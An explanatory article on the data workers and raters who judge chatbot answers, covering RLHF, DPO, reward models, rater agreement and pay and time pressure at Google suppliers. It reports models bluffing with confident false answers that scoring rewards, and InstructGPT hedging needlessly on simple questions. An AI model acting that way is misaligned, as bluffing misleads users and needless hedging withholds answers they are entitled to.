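# The human workers who correct AI models: how the work is done, how it is paid, and what it does to the models

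## What the work is and who does it

AI models learn partly from data workers, whom AI companies pay in large numbers to prepare training material and to judge and correct what the models produce. Most of these workers are self-employed or employed by other firms. Some label photographs or transcribe speech. Others, called raters, compare, score, fact-check or rewrite the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Part of a rater's job is to catch answers that sound right but are wrong, a common and persistent fault of these systems.

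In a common task called preference comparison, the rater sees a question that someone might ask a chatbot and has to pick the better of two answers. For example, the question might be "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" One answer gives the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and adds that Kalai, a computer scientist, completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The other politely says that the model does not know the title and suggests a library catalogue.

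The first answer looks more helpful, but it is false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave it in May 2025. The second answer was invented for this example. Asked the same question, DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. None of the three models got the title or the year right. The wording does not reveal the mistake, so a rater who does not look up the dissertation can judge the answer only by how it sounds.

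### Why models produce plausible errors

A plausible error is an answer that is fluent and convincing but wrong. Computer scientists usually call a factual error of this kind a hallucination. Kalai and three colleagues trace such errors to two stages of a model's training. Three of the four are at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text which sequences of words are likely. That works well for spelling or grammar, where there is a pattern to pick up. It works badly for a fact like a stranger's birthday, which follows from nothing else. If the text mentions the date once or never, the model learns what a birthday looks like without learning which one is correct. The proof compares writing with an easier job: sorting a pile of statements, half of them valid and half wrong, into the two kinds. Any language model can do this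 sorting, because it assigns each statement a probability, and one can count as valid whatever scores above a threshold. The result, slightly simplified, is

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − two correction terms.

The first correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

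Later training could in principle cure this, since a model can always answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable and blame the way developers score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, which is more than the zero for admitting ignorance, however small *p* is. If the test instead deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, the average score for a guess would be *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and answering raises a model's average score only when it is more than 90% sure.

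Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some. This half of their case, an argument from incentives, explains why a model built to score well would bluff, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's bluffing comes from the scoring. Raters can add to the problem. Developers train models towards the answers that raters prefer, so a rater who chooses the confident false title also rewards a bluff.

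### How often current models are wrong

How often a model is wrong depends heavily on the questions and on how readily it declines to answer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported its tests of the model in a *System Card* (2026). According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that document, the model got 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. The model had no web search, so the test was harder than much ordinary use.

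Error rates are much lower on everyday questions. The news site AIgazine reported results from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, a model now several generations old, on prompts that imitate real conversations. Only 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a long response makes many claims, any of which may be wrong. It also matters more to a rater, who would find a major error in roughly one response in seventeen.

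OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test on conversations where users had complained of factual mistakes. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these hand-picked conversations are far higher than in normal use, so they can't be used to estimate how often customers see errors.

Knowing more has not made models reliably better at admitting what they do not know. Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the models tested for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, an independent benchmark, but *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on its release, ranks it only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it should have declined. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 had. It therefore gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly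 lower. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure. These results would be expected if the argument about scoring is correct, although other causes could also produce them.

### The kinds of data work

Correcting chatbots is a recent form of an older trade. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, divided that trade into three functions, a division researchers still use. In France in 2017 and 2018, they collected 908 replies to a questionnaire on a French website for small paid tasks, and interviewed workers, AI companies and the owners of such websites.

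Trainers prepare data before a system exists. Workers recorded themselves reading sentences aloud, thought up five ways to ask a voice assistant about the weather, or outlined tomatoes in photographs of salads. One woman worked out that the photographs were for a nutrition app. Another worker, 25 and unemployed, did not understand the task and supposed only that "it must be useful to someone, for something".

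Verifiers check the output of systems that are already running. One verifier, a transcriber identified as J., spent six months listening to recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant. Most recordings were between 3 and 15 seconds long. She compared what she heard with the assistant's own transcript, corrected the mistakes and tagged noises that might explain them. Other verifiers scored how well search results matched a query.

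The imitator does the job that customers believe a machine is doing. An intern at a start-up selling luxury travel advice told the researchers that its supposedly automatic recommendations came from low-paid workers in Madagascar. Companies do this largely because good training data is expensive. Clients paid one or two cents to have a picture put into a simple category, but a few dollars to have every pixel of it assigned to an object. A start-up could find it cheaper to skip the machine learning and send customers' requests to people. Amazon, however, was open about the human work, selling its task website, Mechanical Turk, as a way for programmers to call on people when software couldn't do a task well.

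Live correction, in which a person checks or repairs an AI system's output while a customer is using the product, falls between verifying and imitating. The French company Julie Desk sold an assistant that arranged meetings by email. For the first eight months its founders answered every request themselves, which was imitation. The software they later used handled about 80% of the work correctly. Human operators fixed the rest and approved each reply before it went out, and Tubaro and colleagues count this final approval as verification.

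Raters do not fit neatly into the scheme either, because chatbot training has changed since it was published. The 2020 paper that set out the scheme could still describe reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through positive and negative signals, as suited only to narrow domains such as games. Developers have since applied it to chatbots, using raters' judgements as the signals. A rater examines a finished answer, as a verifier does, and the verdict becomes training material, as a trainer's labels do. J. is the nearest forerunner, because her corrected transcripts went back to the engineers so that the assistant would not repeat its mistakes.

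The three researchers also predicted that the work would last. When computers learned to tell a dog from other animals, clients kept buying labels but asked for finer ones, down to the pixel. The rise of the rater supports their prediction so far, because better models created a new kind of task. It is weaker evidence that any particular kind of task, or the people who do it, will stay in demand.

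### Who hires the workers, and who they are

AI developers seldom employ data workers directly. Instead, they buy the work through outsourcing firms or task platforms. An outsourcing firm employs people, often in an office, and serves the developer under contract. A task platform is a website that gives tasks to people it treats as self-employed, who usually work from home. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports that human managers direct the workers at outsourcing firms, while software largely manages those on platforms.

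Platforms and firms each have advantages for the buyer. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) cites ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that helped launch the current era of AI. More than 50,000 people labelled it through Mechanical Turk, and no office could have hired and dismissed that many so quickly. But a crowd of strangers is hard to supervise, and a developer with confidential data or an unreleased product has reason to prefer a firm. The two forms overlap. The platforms Clickworker and Appen now also recruit, train and supervise teams for particular clients, and Microsoft runs its own platform, UHRS, which workers can enter only through intermediaries such as these.

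Many of the people who do this work have university degrees, even though the tasks may look simple. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed Egyptian platform workers and found that about seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree. Three quarters were men, and three quarters were between 18 and 34. Nearly half had another job, usually full-time, and on average they spent 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Some suspected that their qualifications counted against them, and one asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?"

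Five officials of the African Content Moderators Union in Kenya co-authored the study by Pidoux and colleagues. All had worked for the outsourcing firms Sama or Majorel and hold degrees, in subjects that include psychology and international relations. Five union officials are not a sample of the workforce, but their backgrounds agree with the Egyptian figures. *Making Data* (2024) portrays a 54-year-old Brazilian broker with a degree in foreign trade who also transcribes audio and helps refine Google's search engine through platforms. Some workers have much more makeshift conditions. During eight months of fieldwork in Bangladesh for *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) met platform workers who rented computers in cyber-cafés and learned from tutorials in languages they barely knew.

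French companies look for French speakers in Madagascar, a former colony where about a quarter of the population speaks the language. Venezuelans turned to the platforms in large numbers when their country's economy collapsed. Developers now also recruit Americans with doctorates to write and judge answers in their own fields.

### How many there are

Nobody has a reliable count of these workers. The most widely cited figure is the World Bank's estimate of 154 to 435 million people in 2023, but it covers online gig workers of every kind, including graphic designers and programmers as well as people who label data. Later sources tend to misdescribe the figure. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) gives it as the number of "platform workers", though the article also deals with food couriers and drivers, whose work is not online. The estimate also cannot serve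 as an upper limit for data work, because it leaves out the employees of outsourcing firms.

A better count would first need an agreed definition. *Another Path for AI Regulation* (Le Bonniec, 2024) excludes engineers, and excludes social media moderators unless their decisions feed into an AI system. Raymond and colleagues use a broader definition that includes people paid to like videos or follow accounts, on the grounds that recommendation software learns from the clicks. Workers cannot always say whether they fit a definition, because some don't know what their work is for. In the French study, some of those who marked tracks in photographs thought the pictures were for a video game, and others guessed they were for a census of racetracks.

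Even with a definition, these workers are hard to count. The Egyptian survey found eleven major platforms and about as many smaller ones. Workers move freely between them, and most had been on a given platform for less than seven months, so the number of accounts would exceed the number of people. Many work only an hour or two a day, so even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of how much work is done. Outsourcing firms are harder to study because confidentiality clauses bind their staff. The map by Pidoux and colleagues, which drew on union members' inside knowledge, shows 17 large firms active in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, but it doesn't give the total number of workers.

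## How a rater's judgement changes a model

Raters change a model indirectly, by supplying examples for its training. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training software adjusts in small steps so that the model's output fits a set of examples better. A rater's verdict on two answers is one of many thousands of examples, and its effect depends on the others and on the training method.

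InstructGPT is a well-documented early case. OpenAI made it in 2022 by further training its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step of the method, and many later methods are variations on it.

### From a prompt to a label

The process starts with prompts, the questions and instructions that people type. Raters wrote almost nine in ten of the 12,725 prompts used in the first stage of InstructGPT's training, because customers did not often give GPT-3 instructions. In the next stage, four in five of the 33,207 prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT.

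In the first stage the raters also wrote the answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. The software goes through a rater's answer word by word (strictly, by pieces of words) and looks up the probability π that the model gave to each word after the words before it. It then changes the parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ ln π(next word | prompt and earlier words),

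which means making the rater's words more likely. A correction works in the same way. If a rater replaces a false dissertation title with the true one, training makes the true title more likely when someone asks that question.

In the next stage, raters compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. InstructGPT's raters saw between four and nine answers at a time. They scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts, and ranked them from best to worst. Ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

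A comparison carries less information than a rewrite, because the rater can only choose among the answers shown. A rater who saw only the three false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation could rank them or call them tied, but the resulting data would not include the correct title.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers wanted candidates to agree with them at least 75% of the time and to average 6 out of 7 on the written answers, though they did not apply these cutoffs strictly. Of the 19 contractors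 who answered a voluntary survey, most were under 35 and had a degree, and the largest national groups were Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans.

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening evidently did not produce the agreement. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so it mostly relied on the reward model to reconcile different raters' tastes.

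### The reward model

A reward model is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward *r*. A developer can use it to score millions of new answers that no rater will see. InstructGPT's reward model began as a language model too. The researchers replaced its final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a score.

Raters supply choices and not scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

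P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it, and if it is higher by 2, 88% will. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the predictions.

Training then looks for rewards that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the software reduces

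loss = −ln σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_other).

Suppose the reward model scores the rater's choice 2 points higher than the rejected answer. The loss is about 0.13, and the parameters hardly change. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the reward only as far as it affected the raters' choices.

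Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such scores predict other people's choices. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, which suggests that the reward models had learned judgements the raters shared, including any shared mistakes.

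### Adjusting the model

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the software adjusts the model to make the words of high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The whole procedure, from collecting raters' choices to training the reward model and adjusting the original model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

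The software does not simply maximise the reward. It also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point, usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that raters have seen, and without a penalty the model might end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time. If π_ref is the starting model and π the adjusted one, the goal is to maximise

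average reward − β × (average of ln[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)]),

where the number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(*r*(answer)/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller β makes rewards count for more.

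This can make a model less truthful. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one cautious and right, the other confident and wrong, and 70% of raters prefer the wrong one. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Suppose also that the model gave the right answer 80% of the time before training, which is odds of 4 to 1. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4. The odds of the right answer fall to about 0.73 to 1, so the model now gives it 42% of the time.

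So a model that was right 80% of the time is now wrong more often than not, even though 30% of raters chose the right answer. If 70% had chosen it, the same training would have made the model right 96% of the time. The result also depends on β, the strength of the penalty. In the first case, the model would still be right 63% of the time with β at 1, but less than 0.1% of the time with β at 0.1.

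OpenAI used a β of only 0.02 for InstructGPT, but the formula describes the result of perfect training, and a real run stops before reaching it. Real reward models also don't fit raters' choices exactly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used published reward models to estimate how likely people were to prefer an answer, and corrected the estimates because such models can be overconfident. The example therefore shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

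### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

*r*(answer) = β ln[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)] + a constant for that prompt.

The constant is hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and there the constant cancels. If raters preferred answer A to answer B, the software can adjust the model directly by reducing

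loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]).

Each step makes A more likely and B less likely, relative to the starting model. The step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In its authors' experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at tasks such as summarising and simple dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as much easier to implement and more stable.

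DPO simplifies the engineering but does not protect against raters' mistakes. In the example above, with the same 70% of raters, the same starting model and β at 0.5, its best solution is again a model that is right 42% of the time.

### What has changed since InstructGPT

Raters' preferences are now one training signal among several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised version dated November 2026) describes current training after pretraining as a mixture of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions in a question-and-answer format. Preference training, by RLHF or DPO, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where most of the innovation now happens, uses automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

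Reinforcement learning has also come to use more computing relative to pretraining. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Lambert puts the comparable figure for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that made verifiable rewards famous, at about 5%, and expects the share to keep growing. Much of the growth is in training that doesn't need a rater to judge each answer. But an automatic check needs something to check against, and there is seldom a reference answer for a biography or a piece of advice.

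Reward models have also become more varied. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) distinguishes between models that return only a score, models that write a critique, and models that apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A bare score is opaque and can reward surface features. A written critique is easier to inspect but less consistent from one run to the next.

Human comparisons can still be used to train the newer kinds of grader. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a grader that scores each answer separately against a rubric. Training rewards the grader when its scores put two answers in the same order as the preference data. The rubric makes the grading more explicit, but if the preference data favour a confident false answer, training pushes both the rubric and the grader towards favouring it too.

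Developers also combine human labels with AI feedback, in which a model does the rating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that repeatedly adds carefully made human labels to guide labelling by language models. Each human label then has more influence, and a mistake in the human set can spread to many machine-made labels. Leading developers still pay for human choices. Anthropic reports that workers from data work platforms help to improve its models by selecting preferred answers, evaluating safety and trying to make the models misbehave.

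### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Raters get tired, misread answers and click the wrong button. These mistakes do surprisingly little damage if they are random. Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer the right answer, and that a fifth of all labels then flip by accident. The right answer would still be preferred in 74% of the labels (80% of the original 90%, plus 20% of the other 10%). Its lead in reward would fall from about 2.2 to 1.05. If the model starts out right 80% of the time and β is 0.5, training on the clean labels would make it right 99.7% of the time, compared with 97% for the noisy labels.

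When many raters make the same mistake, however, training can make the model less accurate. Suppose that 60% of raters do not look anything up and always choose the more confident answer, which is wrong. The other 40% check, and nine in ten of them choose the right answer. The right answer then wins only 36% of comparisons, and the same training lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 56%. Collecting more labels does not help, because it only makes the estimate of that 36% more precise, from within about ten percentage points with 100 labels to within about one with 10,000.

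Whether raters go wrong in the same direction therefore matters more for training than how often they go wrong. They are likely to share a mistake when a wrong answer is plausible, since an answer that sounds right to one rater will probably sound right to others. The way the task is set up can add to this. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports a recurring finding that workers who check a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it if it is plausible, because disagreeing takes more effort.

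Instructions can also bias every rater in the same direction. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was part of the cause, but they did not test this. If they are right, the raters' judgements helped make the model too cautious, just as rewarding bluffs can teach a model to bluff.

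### Gold tasks, agreement scores and combined votes

Companies have several ways to check raters' work, and these are generally better at finding random mistakes than shared ones. One way is to mix in gold tasks, whose answers the company already knows, with ordinary work and warn or remove raters who get too many wrong. This catches raters who click at random, but it catches those who fall for plausible errors only if some gold tasks contain such errors and whoever wrote the answer key looked up the facts. If the key is wrong, the task counts against a rater who looked up the facts and answered correctly.

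An agreement score measures how often raters give the same label. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Statisticians therefore use corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.45, if each answer in a pair is equally likely to win and there are no ties. Even a high kappa would not prove that the raters were right. Two independent raters agree on about 73% of two-way choices whether each is right 84% of the time or wrong 84% of the time.

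With several labels for each item, a company can take a majority vote. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, the figure rises to 94%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, as could happen with especially convincing errors, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three raters and 32% with five, because it favours the answer each rater is more likely to give. If raters who are right 80% of the time all make the same mistakes, voting does not improve accuracy.

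A majority vote also counts careful and careless raters equally. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each rater's reliability without an answer key. It usually starts by treating the majority label as the truth. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, such as passing a false statement or rejecting a true one. Next it recalculates the most probable labels, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. If true and false statements are equally common and raters err equally often on both, one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

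*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares methods for combining raters' votes on which category a product belongs to, using three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label more often than majority voting, by 6 to 7 percentage points. The advantage fell to 3 to 3.5 points when none of the voters was deliberately hostile. A simpler scheme, which gave raters more weight for agreeing with the consensus, hardly improved on majority voting. The weights of both expert and mediocre raters rose to the maximum.

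These votes were independent, however, and Dawid–Skene relies on that. If most raters believe the same plausible errors, the method's first guess at the truth is wrong, and it can mark down the few raters who checked. A company will notice only if someone looks up at least some of the answers. Split votes are a sensible place to start, but checking only those would miss any falsehood that every rater believed.

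### When disagreement is not a mistake

Gold tasks, agreement scores and majority votes treat a rater who differs from the rest as a faulty instrument. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. They argue that people disagree on questions such as whether a comment is offensive because they have different experiences and values, and that a majority vote discards the smaller group's answers. A company can raise its agreement score by dropping raters who dissent, but this makes the labels less representative.

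Reducing five votes to one label hides which cases were close, because a vote of five to nothing and a vote of three to two produce the same label. If the same people are always in the minority, it also removes their view from the data. Training a reward model on the individual votes keeps some information about close cases, because a narrow majority produces a small difference in reward. But the model still learns one score for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving more weight to a minority's raters when a text particularly affects that group.

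A company can keep more of the disagreement between raters by training on the proportion who chose each label, or by predicting how particular groups would vote. One method, called jury learning, lets a developer decide whose predicted votes count. In one study that Munir and colleagues cite, changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

This criticism applies less to questions of fact. A rater who accepts a false dissertation title has made an error rather than expressed a different perspective, and training a model on the proportion of raters who believed the title would preserve that error. Discarding dissent can still be harmful, because the one rater who disagrees may be the only one who checked the title.

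In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what a rater's judgement is for, and he distinguishes three roles it can play. It can be an *extension* of the developer's own judgement, when raters apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. It can be *evidence* about something the developer does not know, either a fact or what a community thinks. Or it can have *authority*, when raters settle a question on behalf of the public and the developer has reason to comply even if it disagrees. Coyne thinks a single rater lacks this authority, but a representative group might have it.

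| Role of the rater | Whom to recruit | Use of agreement scores | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Suitable | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Suitable | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Unsuitable | Keep the proportions |
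| Authority | A random or representative sample | Unsuitable | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI chose raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues also say that the model follows the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, had earlier described the process as researchers passing on their judgements through contract workers they select and instruct. In a 2022 project, Anthropic instead let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes that project as evidence.

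A company that mixes the roles can defeat its own purpose, for example by removing raters who disagree with its staff when it wants to know what the public finds offensive. OpenAI asked raters to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose idea of harm they should apply. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree, though he does not test this. He also warns that a company might claim to defer to its raters while keeping control of the result, and so appear less responsible for it than it is.

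Coyne proposes splitting a rating into separate questions and treating each according to its role. The developer can decide the tone of an answer, but evidence should settle whether a drug dose is correct, and a developer's staff normally know no more about that than the raters. This approach seems right for plausible errors, and it means choosing raters for what they know or can find out, not for agreeing with the company. However, more questions require more data and training, and someone must still decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. Coyne leaves that decision open, but raters who give a single overall preference already make the same trade-off without anyone stating it.

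### Ratings that only measure a model

Developers also ask raters to compare finished models, and use these ratings to evaluate the models rather than train them. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training, and included raters who had not produced any training data. Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

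OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Raters could therefore prefer a helpful-looking answer with a factual mistake during training and reject the same answer in the evaluation. OpenAI said that putting helpfulness second in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which it left for later.

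Ratings can influence which model customers get even when they are used only for measurement. A developer might make ten versions of a model and release the one that raters like best. The ratings would not have changed any parameters, so the company could truthfully say that it does not train on its raters' scores.

Comparing models by raters' preferences also has the same weakness as training on those preferences. In the earlier example, training cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 42%. If the same raters compared the old and new versions, with a coin toss whenever both gave the same answer, they would still prefer the new one about 58% of the time. The developer would need to check the answers against the facts to find the fault. OpenAI did something like this for tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a text the rater can see. InstructGPT added invented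 information in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

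## How raters check answers that sound right

A model trained on raters' choices picks up the mistakes that raters share, so it matters how they check answers and what they tend to miss. Google's raters have described their work in unusual detail. For an investigation that the Guardian published in September 2025, the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that supplies raters to Google. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom she quotes, reposted the article on his blog as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

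### One task from start to finish

A rater starts by reading guidelines that explain what makes a good answer and how much to check it. Some of Google's guidelines became public in 2023, when its chatbot was still called Bard. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports that raters judged whether an answer was helpful on six points, including how specific, fresh and coherent it was. They also had to watch for inaccurate or misleading content, relying only on their "current knowledge or quick web search". The guidelines did not require them to "perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness.

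One example in the guidelines was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called the date "verifiably incorrect" but minor in context. That is reasonable if the user only wants to know who Jackson was, and checking every date would be slow. But raters can't know whether an answer's errors are minor until they have checked it. Another example concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, where one wrong digit could be dangerous.

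One GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that her tasks showed a prompt, written by a user or generated artificially, with two answers. She chose the answer that fitted the guidelines better and rated it for any violations. She had to judge factuality, which is whether an answer is true, and groundedness, which is whether it cites accurate sources. An answer can pass either check and fail the other. A chatbot might give the right title for Adam Kalai's dissertation but link to a page that never mentions it. It might also copy a wrong title from a website, in which case the source supports the claim even though the claim is false.

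*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for checking a single sentence that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, gave to a group of skilled raters. The rater splits the sentence into separate claims, searches for evidence for and against each one, copies out the most relevant quotations and uses them to explain each verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate. In one example, the rater must confirm that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. To do this, the rater needs one source for an adult's daily requirement (40 mg) and another for the content of 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg).

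At GlobalLogic, other raters then judged the same task, and those who disagreed met to settle the difference. The worker who described the task said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli said that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the decision. A meeting helps if one rater can show the other a source, but the rater who gives in may be the only one who looked up the fact. Meetings also make agreement scores less informative, because the final ratings are no longer independent.

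### Time, expertise and pay at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, which belongs to the Japanese group Hitachi, began this work in 2023 with 25 "super raters" and later had almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. Many had been teachers, and others were writers or had doctorates in subjects such as physics. After repeated layoffs in 2025, about 1,500 super raters and generalist raters remained. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, so GlobalLogic's raters may not be typical.

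One rater who joined early in 2024 at first had 30 minutes for each task. About six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Workers in one of DeepMind's experiments judged about 25 single sentences an hour. At that pace, a 500-word response with 25 sentences would take an hour to check in full, and 15 minutes would be enough for about six sentences. Some sentences need no checking, but a task with two responses has twice as many to read.

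Other raters described similar pressure. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, an experienced writer from North Carolina, started after less than a week of training. Her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but within days they asked why she had spent an hour on a task. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

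Alba had found the same complaint in 2023 at two other Google suppliers, Appen and Accenture, where documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned the US Congress that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He also said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long, which Google disputed.

Until December 2024, raters at GlobalLogic could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question given to someone with no scientific background. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new rule, which the news site TechCrunch had seen: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."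 Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they did not know. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it had harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better".

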